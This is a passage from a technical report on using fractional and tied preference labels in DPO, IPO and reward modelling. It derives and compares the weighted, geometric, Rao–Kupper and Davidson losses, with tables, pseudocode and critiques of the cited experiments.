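These probabilities can be badly calibrated. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts a judge's score differences into probabilities in order to rank models. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the plain logistic conversion had a calibration error of 0.14, meaning the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 14 percentage points on average. Rescaling the score differences by one fitted constant reduced the error to 0.03.

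Graded answers are a third source of fractional labels. Annotators for Llama 3 chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but training used only pairs with the top two grades and treated them alike. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose keeping every grade and giving each a number in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response.

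Without such an instruction, "slightly better" may describe the size of a difference rather than the share of people who would notice it. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone may prefer the correct one, but only slightly. The vote share would then be close to 1, while the graded label would be 0.75. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this distinction because it uses one number, the reward difference, for both the size of the gap and the level of agreement.

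### The weighted loss

For a label p, the loss is the weighted average of the two DPO losses:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

This loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the model's prediction. DPO researchers often call it conservative DPO, or cDPO, after Eric Mitchell's 2023 proposal to use it as label smoothing for noisy data.

This has the same form as the average DPO loss over many binary votes, with the label p in place of the true preference γ. The gradient is therefore

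σ(d) − p,

the policy's implied preference minus the labelled one, and the minimum is at

d = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a gradient of the same form for ordinary DPO, averaged over random labels. So with unlimited votes, fractional labels would give the policy no new information. Their advantage is that a single entry has a finite target, whereas a binary label sets the target probability to 1, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out.

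For p = 0.75, the target margin is ln 3, or 1.10. The loss there is 0.562 rather than zero because no prediction can remove the uncertainty in the label. Dividing the target by β converts it to log-probability units. At β = 0.1, the policy must raise the log-probability of the first response relative to the second by 10.99 over the reference policy, which multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

An overconfident judge can change this target a great deal. If the judge reports 0.90 for a response that 75% of people prefer, the target margin doubles to 2.20, and at β = 0.1 the factor on the odds rises from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion. Halving β while keeping the correct label would have the same effect on the target odds.

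*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains why β and the judges' reliability are hard to separate. In its account, β is an inverse measure of the noise in judges' preferences, in units of the policy's log ratio. A 75% majority among careless judges can indicate a larger difference in quality than the same majority among careful ones. The same fraction may therefore require a different β in two datasets, even if both report their vote shares accurately.

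### Evidence from graded labels

Liu and colleagues give a statistical argument for fractional labels. They assume that labels are unbiased, meaning that if 80% of the population prefers the first response, the average label over many annotators is 0.8, whatever grades are available. With the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, 60% of annotators could choose the first response and 40% could report a tie. Because the weighted loss is linear in p, the average loss depends only on the average label, so finer grades leave the average loss unchanged but reduce the random variation around it. They prove that this lowers a standard bound on overfitting, and they extend the proof to DPO.

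The assumption is strict because it requires equal numbers of people to switch to a tie from each side. Suppose that 75 of 100 people would choose the first response if they had to name a winner, and that 20 of the 100 switch to a tie button when one is available. The average label stays at 0.75 only if ten people switch from each side, leaving 65 wins, 15 losses and 20 ties. Those ten people are 40% of the minority but only 13% of the majority. If both groups switch at the same rate, the average label falls to 0.70. People in the minority may well be less sure of their choice and so switch at a higher rate, but the rate won't necessarily be high enough to make the numbers equal.

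To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained small reward models on a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs. They treated a much larger reward model's probability for each pair as the true preference. They either used this probability as the label or randomly rounded it to one of five, three or two levels, so that it still equaled the probability on average. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, averaged over five training runs.

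| Labels used in training | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1) | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding the label 0.5. But on held-out pairs from the training dataset, replacing binary labels with exact ones improved results by only about half a percentage point or less. The experiment's design also favours fractional labels, because the random rounding satisfies the assumption of unbiased labels exactly and makes the binary labels noisier than if they were assigned by picking the higher-scoring response.

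In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties instead of none, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. Results on RewardBench were mixed, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Models trained only on ties learned nothing, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

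The ties had a much clearer effect on overconfidence. Without them, the Gemma reward model's average loss against the larger model's probabilities was 6.48, while always predicting 0.5 would have given 0.693. The model ranked most pairs correctly but was extremely confident when it was wrong. With 25% ties, its loss fell to 0.60. This fits the gradient, since every tie pulls large margins back toward zero.

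Liu and colleagues prefer fractional labels to a model with a separate probability for ties, because fractional labels need no extra constant and extend easily to five or more grades. They ran experiments only on reward models, so only the theory supports using fractional labels to train DPO policies.

### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, argue that the weighted loss is the wrong way to use fractions in DPO. In the ordinary DPO loss, they replace the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both. For a label p of at least 0.5, the winner's probability becomes

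π(first)^p × π(second)^(1−p),

and the loser's becomes the same expression with the exponents exchanged. They treat the reference policy's probabilities in the same way and ignore the normalising constants. In the difference of logarithms, the first response has the coefficient p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the second has the opposite coefficient. The whole change therefore amounts to multiplying the margin by 2p − 1:

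loss = −log σ( (2p − 1)d ).

By the chain rule, the gradient is −(2p − 1)σ(−(2p − 1)d). For p = 0.75, where 2p − 1 = 0.5, the table compares this gradient with those of the weighted loss and ordinary DPO.

| Reward margin d | Weighted loss, p = 0.75 | Geometric loss, p = 0.75 | Ordinary DPO, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.88 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
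| 2 | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.24 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

With a 75% label, both fractional losses push the margin up half as strongly as ordinary DPO at d = 0. At d = 2, the weighted loss pulls the margin back toward 1.10, while the geometric loss still pushes it up. The geometric loss has no finite optimum for any label above 50%, so a fractional label slows training at first but doesn't limit how far the margin can grow. At large margins, a 75% label produces a stronger push than a 100% label under this loss, because the smaller multiplier delays the point at which the logistic curve flattens.

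A tie (p = 0.5) affects training under the weighted loss but not under the geometric loss. The weighted loss becomes the balanced loss, which pushes the margin back to zero. The geometric loss is log 2 at every margin, so its gradient is always zero, as if the developer had dropped the pair.

Furuta and colleagues defend this by arguing that the weighted loss would balance the likelihoods of two equally good responses, causing unnecessary updates. That isn't quite right, because with equal weights the loss keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses and has no effect on a tied pair until other pairs have moved those odds.

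### Results with geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They labelled the training pairs with the larger PaLM 2-L, using the probabilities it assigned to the answers "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of presentation. Existing datasets contained few labels in the middle of the range, so they built new pairs by pairing preferred responses from those datasets with responses from PaLM 2-L. They also made a dataset of everyday plans, Plasma Plan, and two subsets with fewer confident labels. For the "Skewed" subset, they removed pairs with labels of 0.8 or more. The binary labels for ordinary DPO also came from PaLM 2-L.

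The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, acting again as the judge, preferred the trained model's response to one written by PaLM 2-L itself.

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Weighted loss | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
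| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

The geometric loss did best on all six datasets, beating ordinary DPO by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The weighted loss did much worse on the planning data. The gap was wider still against plans by GPT-4, where the win rates on the full Plasma Plan dataset were 66.2% for DPO, 35.7% for the weighted loss and 72.4% for the geometric loss. Furuta and colleagues also tried online training, in which either a reward model or the policy labelled fresh responses, and the geometric loss did best in both cases.

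They report that the improvements are statistically significant, but they trained only one model per setting. A significance test on those models' responses can't show how much the win rates would change with a different random seed. This uncertainty matters more for the small lead over ordinary DPO than for the large gap on the planning data.

### Better fit and worse text

Furuta and colleagues attribute the weak results of the weighted loss to a mismatch of objectives, concluding that fitting the preference distribution better can still give worse text. They used the trained policies' margins to predict which of two plans the judge would prefer. All three methods did well on pairs like those in training, but on pairs containing plans by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% and 66.3%. The weighted loss gave the best accuracy on average, although its policy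 wrote the weakest plans.

A policy can minimize the weighted loss and still favor the less preferred answer. Suppose that a reference policy produces answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, that each answer is a single token, and that 60% of people prefer B. At β = 1, the best fit multiplies the odds of B by 1.5, which raises its probability only to 0.39. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, would still select A. A policy that gave B a probability of 0.96 would produce the preferred answer far more often, but its weighted loss at β = 1 would be 1.64, compared with a minimum of 0.67. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) also shows, using randomly generated policies over three responses, that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate.

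In this example, though, the low β causes the problem. At β = 0.1, the policy that fits the labels perfectly gives B a probability of 0.96. The weighted loss produces a cautious policy when β is large enough to heavily penalize departures from the reference policy.

The experiments don't separate the two explanations. On every dataset except TL;DR, Furuta and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO and the weighted loss but β = 0.3 for the geometric loss. At the start of training, the gradients of both fractional losses are proportional to β(2p − 1)/2, so the geometric loss's initial gradient on each pair was three times as large. The optimiser may have evened out some of that difference. They chose 0.3 after testing values from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan, but they report such a test only for ordinary DPO and the geometric loss. On the Skewed dataset, where every label was below 0.8, the weighted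 loss's targets were limited to 13.9 log-probability units, while the other two losses had no limit. A smaller β would have raised that limit, but they report no results with one.

On TL;DR, where all three methods used β = 0.5, the weighted loss trailed the geometric loss by 21 prompts in 1,000 and slightly beat ordinary DPO. Furuta and colleagues also trained on the dataset's original pairs, most of which the judge had labelled either close to 0.5 or above 0.95. Win rates against the dataset's preferred summaries were 63.0% for DPO, 65.8% for the weighted loss and 66.1% for the geometric loss. This is the closest their experiments come to testing near-ties, and it gives little reason to think that ignoring such pairs is better than returning their margins to zero.

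The judge may also have favoured longer plans rather than better ones. For the goal "grab other dirty laundry", the published example from the weighted loss has three steps: gather the laundry, put it in a basket and carry it to the laundry room. The DPO example has six, including a check that the basket is secure. The judge's instructions called for complete and informative plans, which could favour the longer one. Two published examples per method are too few to establish a pattern, but human ratings or a comparison at equal length would help settle the question. In a separate check, PaLM 2-L agreed with human judges on 81.3% of plan comparisons.

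Better fit can therefore give worse text. The evidence that this explains the poor planning results is weaker, because β changed along with the loss.

### Fractional labels in IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO, gives even a binary label a finite target. They trace DPO's unlimited margins to its use of the log-odds of a preference, which go to infinity as the preference becomes certain. IPO maximises the preference probability itself, minus a KL penalty weighted by τ. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the penalty still constrains the policy when every judge agrees.

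Let h be the difference between the two responses in log(policy probability / reference probability), so that d = βh. For a clear pair, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive the loss

( h − 1/(2τ) )².

The target comes from using the pair in both orders. The recorded order has label 1 and contributes (h − 1/τ)², while the reverse order has label 0 and contributes h². Their average is smallest when h is halfway between 0 and 1/τ.

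For a fractional label, weight the loss for a win by the first response by p and the loss for a win by the second by 1 − p:

p( h − 1/(2τ) )² + (1 − p)( h + 1/(2τ) )².

Expanding the squares gives h² − h(2p − 1)/τ plus a constant. Completing the square then gives

( h − (2p − 1)/(2τ) )² + constant,

so the target for h is (2p − 1)/(2τ). The table compares it with the target of the weighted DPO loss, with β and τ both set to 0.1.

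| Label p | Target h, weighted DPO loss | Target h, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO's target is linear in p, which makes it much less sensitive to errors in confident labels. Changing a label from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the DPO target by 16.5 units and the IPO target by 0.4. For a tie, the IPO loss is h², so the policy again learns to keep the reference odds. The gradient of this loss is 2h, which keeps growing as the policy moves away from those odds, whereas the gradient of the balanced DPO loss levels off at one half.

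*C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO's ordinary loss corresponds to a fractional label. For a clear pair, the loss has a target reward margin of 0.5, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a preference probability of σ(0.5), or about 62%.

In the experiments by Furuta and colleagues, fractional targets did not consistently improve IPO. They raised its win rate against PaLM 2-L's responses on Anthropic Harmless (from 80.4% to 81.9%) and on the Skewed planning data (from 47.6% to 52.4%), but lowered it on the other four datasets. A geometric version of IPO, which keeps the binary target and multiplies each pair's loss by (2p − 1)², had the highest win rate of the three methods on all six datasets. It also gives exact ties zero weight, and it was also run with a different regularisation setting from the other two.

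## Preference models that give a tie its own probability

A label of 0.5 can mean that ten annotators split five to five, or that all ten reported a tie. Both results have the same average, so the weighted DPO loss and IPO treat them alike. A preference model with three outcomes can distinguish them, because it predicts how often annotators will prefer the first response, prefer the second or report a tie. The two standard models of this kind, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, extend the Bradley–Terry model and depend on the policy only through the reward margin d.

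### A threshold for noticing a difference

The Rao–Kupper model builds on an interpretation of Bradley–Terry in which judges perceive quality with some error. Suppose the true reward difference is d and the judge perceives d + ε, where the random error ε varies between judgments. The judge picks the first response if the perceived difference is positive. If ε follows the logistic distribution, which has the bell-shaped density σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), the judge picks the first response with probability σ(d), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

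To represent differences too small to notice, Rao and Kupper added a threshold α, as Chen and colleagues recount. The judge declares a tie if the perceived difference lies between −α and α, so the first response wins only if d + ε is greater than α. This gives

P(first wins) = σ(d − α)

P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

In terms of the strengths λ = eʳ, with ν = e^α, the same model is

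P(first wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + νλ₂)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / [ (λ₁ + νλ₂)(νλ₁ + λ₂) ].

A response's probability of an outright win equals its Bradley–Terry probability of beating an opponent ν times as strong as the actual one. At ν = 1, the threshold is zero, ties have zero probability, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Guo and colleagues use this model too, writing φ for ν, and interpret α as the uncertainty and noise in the two strengths. In the derivation, however, the noise is ε, and α sets the threshold that a perceived difference must exceed for the judge to state a preference. More noise produces fewer ties between equal responses. With α = 1.10, equal responses tie half the time. If a judge's errors double in size and the threshold stays the same, α halves to 0.55, because the model measures rewards in units of the error. The share of ties then falls to 27%, since larger errors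 push more of the perceived differences past the threshold.

### Keeping the odds between the two wins

Davidson started from a rule about choices, Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Suppose three times as many judges choose the first response as the second when they must name a winner. By Luce's axiom, the ratio among judges who still name a winner should remain three to one after a tie button appears. In general,

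P(first wins) / P(second wins) = λ₁ / λ₂ = e^d.

The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. At d = 2 and ν = 3, its ratio is 16.5, while e² is 7.4.

Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The geometric mean is small whenever either probability is small. For 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Using the ordinary average would give every pair the same chance of a tie, however unequal its two responses.

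These two requirements determine the model. Let w be the probability that the first response wins. The second then wins with probability we^−d, and the geometric mean of the two is we^(−d/2). With 2ν as the constant of proportionality, the probability of a tie is 2νwe^(−d/2). The three probabilities must sum to one, so

P(first wins) = w = 1 / (1 + e^−d + 2νe^(−d/2)).

At ν = 0, the Bradley–Terry model returns.

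The factor of 2 follows the notation of Chen and colleagues. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* use ν for the whole constant, so ν = 1 in this report is ν = 2 in those papers. A developer who copies a value from one paper into code based on another can easily be off by a factor of two.

Edwards points out that when ν = 1, in the notation used here, the model behaves as if the judge compared the responses twice, independently and with half the margin each time, and declared a tie whenever the two comparisons disagreed. At this value the denominator becomes (1 + e^(−d/2))², so the first response wins with probability σ(d/2)².

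### How quickly ties become rare

Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in the Davidson model. The table compares the two models at these values.

| Reward margin d | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 71.1% / 24.6% / 4.3% | 53.4% / 39.3% / 7.2% |
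| 4 | 94.8% / 4.6% / 0.6% | 77.6% / 21.0% / 1.4% |
| 6 | 99.3% / 0.7% / 0.1% | 90.7% / 9.0% / 0.2% |

The models give the same tie probability when two responses are equally good, but very different ones when they are not. At d = 6, a tie is about 14 times as likely under Davidson as under Rao–Kupper.

The reason is that the probability of a tie falls faster with the margin d in the Rao–Kupper model than in the Davidson model. Under Rao–Kupper, a tie at a large margin requires an error that cancels most of d, and the logistic distribution makes the probability of such an error shrink like e^−d. Under Davidson, the tie probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities. The loss probability also shrinks like e^−d, but the win probability approaches one, so the square root of their product shrinks like e^(−d/2). Each extra unit of margin eventually divides the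 tie probability by about 2.7 under Rao–Kupper and 1.6 under Davidson.

The models therefore disagree about what happens when a judge fails to pick a much better response. Under Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, such a judge is at most eight times as likely to declare a tie as to pick the worse response, however large the margin. Under Davidson with ν = 1, the ratio is 2e^(d/2), which is 5.4 at a margin of d = 2 and 40 at d = 6. The Davidson model will predict too few gross misjudgments at large margins if these usually come from careless readers who pick a winner at random, but it will do better than Rao–Kupper if careless readers tend to declare ties.

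### What the tie parameter fixes

When two responses are equal (d = 0), the tie parameter ν sets the probability of a tie, which is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and ν/(ν + 1) in the Davidson model.

| Ties between equal responses | Rao–Kupper ν | Threshold α | Davidson ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 80% | 9 | 2.20 | 4 |

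In the 33% row, a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely at d = 0. A tie is the most likely outcome for equal responses only if ν is above 2 in the Rao–Kupper model or above 0.5 in the Davidson model. Below those values, a tie isn't the most likely outcome at any margin, so a developer who sorted pairs by the model's most likely outcome would never classify one as a tie. A tie remains the most likely outcome up to a margin of 0.85 in the Rao–Kupper model at ν = 3, and up to 1.39 in the Davidson model at ν = 1.

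The share of ties in a dataset is a poor estimate of the probability of a tie between equal responses. Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset have a margin of 0 and half a margin of 2. With the settings used by Chen and colleagues, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 37% ties overall and the Davidson model 45%, although both give equal responses a 50% chance of a tie. A developer who used the 37% as the Rao–Kupper tie probability for equal responses would set ν to 2.2 instead of 3. Estimating ν jointly with the margins avoids this error. Chen and colleagues note that developers can tune ν, but they fixed it by assumption in their own work.

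The threshold α is on the same scale as the reward margin, so how far the policy must move to reach it depends on β. A threshold of 1.10 equals the weighted loss's target margin for a 75% label, so at β = 0.1 the policy must change the odds by the same factor of 59,049 to reach it.

### What happens to the margin when ties are dropped

Whether discarding tied pairs distorts the margins fitted to the rest depends on how judges produce ties.

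If judges follow the Davidson model, dropping ties does not change the fitted margin. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists among the model's basic properties that, given that the outcome is not a tie, the win probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. In the example with d = 2, the remaining verdicts favour the first response by 53.4 to 7.2, or e² to 1, so the fitted margin is still 2.

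Dropping ties loses information if the developer already knows ν. With 1,000 independent judgments of a pair whose margin is 2, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 0.10 using every judgment and about 0.125 without the ties, which number about 393. Restoring the original precision without ties would take 54% more judgments.

Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the margin. The threshold removes a larger share of the weaker response's wins than of the stronger one's, because most of the weaker response's wins come from perceived differences only just on its side of zero. The log-odds among the remaining verdicts are

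ln[ (1 + νe^d) / (1 + νe^−d) ].

For d = 2 and ν = 3, this gives ln(71.1/4.3), or 2.80. The formula increases margins near zero by half and adds at most α, or 1.10, to large margins. The error changes the size of the preference but not its direction. At β = 0.1, the extra 0.80 multiplies the target odds between the two responses by about 3,000. A larger β would offset much of this, so a developer who tunes β on held-out data may correct most of the error without knowing it exists.

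In the Davidson model, the number of draws between a single pair of competitors has no effect on the estimated gap in their strength. Some statisticians consider this a defect, because many draws suggest that the competitors are close. Edwards reports this objection from the statistician H. A. David and illustrates it with two chess players. If one wins 48 games and the other 24, the estimated strength ratio is 2. If they instead win 32 and 8 and draw 32, their scores are still 48 to 24 with half a point for each draw, but the model estimates a ratio of 4.

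The second set of results gives three different margins, depending on the treatment of draws:

- 0.69 if each draw counts as half a win for each player
- 0.93 under the Rao–Kupper model
- 1.39 under the Davidson model

Both tie models reproduce the observed 32, 8 and 32 exactly, because each has two adjustable numbers, a margin and a tie parameter, and there are only two free proportions to match. Data on a single pair therefore cannot show which model is right, however much is collected.

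Comparisons among three items can, in principle, distinguish the Davidson model from the Rao–Kupper model. In the Davidson model, the odds among decisive verdicts multiply, so if A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A should beat C by 16 to 1. In the Rao–Kupper model they do not quite multiply. With ν = 3 and a margin of 1 at each step, multiplying the odds gives A 95.0% of decisive verdicts against C, while the model gives 94.3%. Detecting so small a difference would take tens of thousands of votes, so the share of ties at large margins is a much more practical test.

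Edwards suggests first estimating strengths from scores that count a draw as half a point, then fitting a tie parameter with the strengths held fixed. This gives the same strengths as using the fractional label 0.5 for each tie. The Davidson model uses half points differently. Firth and colleagues explain that its estimates depend only on the total number of ties and each item's wins plus half its ties. In a tournament where everyone meets equally often, the estimated strengths therefore follow the order of the points table, whatever the tie parameter. Edwards notes that the Rao–Kupper model doesn't always preserve this order. Preserving it matters more for leaderboards than for DPO, where most responses appear in only a few comparisons.

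### What happens when judges must name a winner

An annotation tool with no tie option records ties as arbitrary wins. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the effect under the Rao–Kupper model. They assume that an annotator who would have declared a tie picks either response with equal probability. The first response is then recorded as the winner with probability P(first wins) + ½P(tie), and a Bradley–Terry model trained on enough such data learns the log-odds of that probability.

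In the example with d = 2 and ν = 3, the first response is the recorded winner 83.4% of the time, and the learned margin is 1.61. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that the learned margin is always closer to zero than the true one, and that the gap never exceeds ln[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 at ν = 3. The relative loss is largest for small margins, which shrink by about a quarter at this ν. They describe the result as a harm from disregarding ties, but it applies when tied pairs are given a forced winner. Under the Rao–Kupper model, discarding those pairs instead pushes the learned margin away from zero.

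| Treatment of ties, true margin 2 | Learned margin, Rao–Kupper (ν = 3) | Learned margin, Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Winner chosen at random | 1.61 | 1.00 |

At ν = 1, the Davidson result is exactly half the true margin for every d. This follows from the two-comparison interpretation, in which breaking a split at random is equivalent to making one comparison with a margin of d/2.

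Liu, Ge and Zhu use their formula to correct the training loss on datasets without ties. The correction assumes that annotators who would have reported a tie choose at random when forced to pick, but a perceptual threshold does not imply this. An annotator whose impression is too faint to report voluntarily may still follow it when forced to choose. The first response then wins whenever d + ε is positive, which has probability σ(d), as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the learned margin has no bias. If annotators behave this way, the correction at ν = 3 would turn a correct margin of 2 into about 2.4.

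Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that many existing labels hide ties, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for which other researchers had trained ten reward models. For 83.6% of its pairs, the average difference in reward lay between −0.6 and 2.94, a range in which the bias can be a considerable part of the margin. In one pair with an average difference close to zero, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. This looks like a tie. But another of their examples, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, also has an average difference of zero, even though one response lists several themes and the other drifts into general remarks about raising children. Many readers would prefer the list, so a small average difference in reward is weak evidence that a person would have called the pair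 a tie.

### One tie parameter for every comparison

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models use the same tie parameter for every judge and every prompt. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* tested them on about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties, involving 129 language models. With a single tie parameter, both had errors above 10% on ties. The paper proposes a separate parameter for each pair of language models, calculated by adding a contribution from each. This reduced the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. The version used to rank the chatbots has 2,580 tie coefficients for 3,455 pairs of language models, so a close fit is unsurprising, but the paper also reports better predictions.

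These errors don't show that people differ in how readily they declare ties. The analysis gives each language model a single score, so it can only represent two models that often write nearly identical answers by raising their tie parameter. Tang and colleagues' finding that draws are more common on very easy prompts may have a similar explanation, since two models are more likely to answer an easy question equally well. DPO gives every response its own reward, so a margin of zero can account for such ties without any change in ν.

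Better evidence comes from different judges assessing the same responses. When most human annotators had called a pair a tie, the model judge tested by Zhang and colleagues still named a winner about half the time. A dataset that mixes human and model verdicts therefore probably needs more than one tie parameter. Votes collected over a long period may also need more than one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes Arena's judges as a large and changing public, and later visitors may use the tie button differently from earlier ones.

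A shared parameter gives the wrong weight to individual verdicts. For example, two annotators may both follow the Rao–Kupper model, but one declares a tie on 10% of equal pairs and the other on 80%.

| Annotator | Probability of a tie at d = 0 | Probability of a tie at d = 2 | Probability that the first wins at d = 0 | Probability that the first wins at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom declares ties | 10% | 4.2% | 45% | 85.8% |
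| Often declares ties | 80% | 53.4% | 10% | 45.1% |

A tie is stronger evidence that the responses are equal when it comes from the annotator who seldom declares one. That annotator is 2.4 times as likely to declare a tie when the margin d is 0 as when it is 2, while the other annotator is only 1.5 times as likely. A verdict for the first response is stronger evidence of a margin when it comes from the annotator who often declares ties. Such a verdict is 4.5 times as likely at d = 2 as at d = 0 from that annotator, and 1.9 times as likely from the other. A model with ν = 3 for everyone would use a ratio of 2.0 for all ties and 2.8 for all wins.

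Giving every response pair its own tie parameter would not solve the problem in DPO. Most pairs have only one label, and the model could fit any tie perfectly by making that pair's ν extremely large, whatever the margin, so the policy would learn nothing from the tie. A developer can instead estimate one parameter per annotator, or per type of prompt, from many comparisons. Estimating one per annotator requires a dataset that records who judged each pair, with enough pairs per annotator to distinguish someone who readily declares ties from someone who happened to receive many equally good responses.

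## DPO losses that include ties: DPO-RK, DPO-D and TODO

To train a policy with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, a developer records which of the three outcomes the judge reported and minimises that outcome's negative log probability. Chen and colleagues built two such losses, DPO-RK from the Rao–Kupper model and DPO-D from the Davidson model. Guo and colleagues built another, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO).

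### One flag, two terms

Each training entry needs a flag t, which is 0 for a clear pair, with the winner stored first, and 1 for a tied pair. The loss on one entry is

loss = (1 − t) × win term + t × tie term.

For DPO-RK, with α = ln ν, the terms are

win term = −log σ(d − α)

tie term = −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1).

For DPO-D, let S = 1 + e^−d + 2νe^(−d/2). Then

win term = log S

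tie term = log S + d/2 − log 2ν.

Swapping the two responses changes d to −d and leaves both tie terms unchanged, so the stored order of a tied pair has no effect.

TODO has the same win term as DPO-RK, and Guo and colleagues write its tie term as

−log[ (e^(2α) − 1) / ( (1 + e^(d+α))(1 + e^(−d+α)) ) ].

The two factors in the denominator are 1/σ(−d − α) and 1/σ(d − α), and e^(2α) = ν², so this is the DPO-RK tie term in another form. The methods differ only in the value of α. Guo and colleagues set α = 0.5 (ν ≈ 1.65), while Chen and colleagues set α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 (ν = 3).

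The following pseudocode computes the loss for a batch that mixes clear and tied pairs.

```
# lp1, lp2: log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy
# ref1, ref2: the same under the reference policy
# is_tie: true for a tied pair; otherwise response 1 is the winner

d = beta * ((lp1 - ref1) - (lp2 - ref2))

if model == "RK":                      # DPO-RK and TODO
    win = -logsigmoid(d - alpha)
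    tie = win - logsigmoid(-d - alpha) - log(exp(2*alpha) - 1)
else:                                  # DPO-D
    win = logsumexp(0, -d, log(2*nu) - d/2)
    tie = win + d/2 - log(2*nu)

loss = mean(where(is_tie, tie, win))
```

The last line averages over all pairs together. Chen and colleagues write their objective as an expectation over wins plus an expectation over ties. If a developer computed these as separate averages, each tie in a batch of 12 clear pairs and 4 ties would count three times as much as each clear pair.

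### What one tie is worth

Both tie terms can be rewritten using only the win probabilities. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that the first and second response win. In the Rao–Kupper model, P₁ is σ(d − α) and P₂ is σ(−d − α), so the tie term is

−log P₁ − log P₂ − log(ν² − 1).

Apart from a constant, this is the sum of the win terms for the two orders. One tie in DPO-RK therefore has the same effect on the policy as two clear pairs, one with each response as the winner.

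In the Davidson model, P(tie) = 2ν√(P₁P₂), so the tie term is

−½ log P₁ − ½ log P₂ − log 2ν.

In DPO-D, the tie term is the average of the win terms for the two orders, again apart from a constant, so a tie counts as half a win for each response.

The label 0.5 gives the balanced loss, −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), which is also an average over both orders but uses Bradley–Terry probabilities. DPO-D changes only these probabilities, while DPO-RK also doubles the weight. As α approaches zero, the Rao–Kupper win probabilities approach the Bradley–Terry ones, and DPO-RK becomes ordinary DPO with every tie entered in both orders at full weight. The constant grows without limit as α approaches zero, but it has no gradient because it doesn't depend on the policy.

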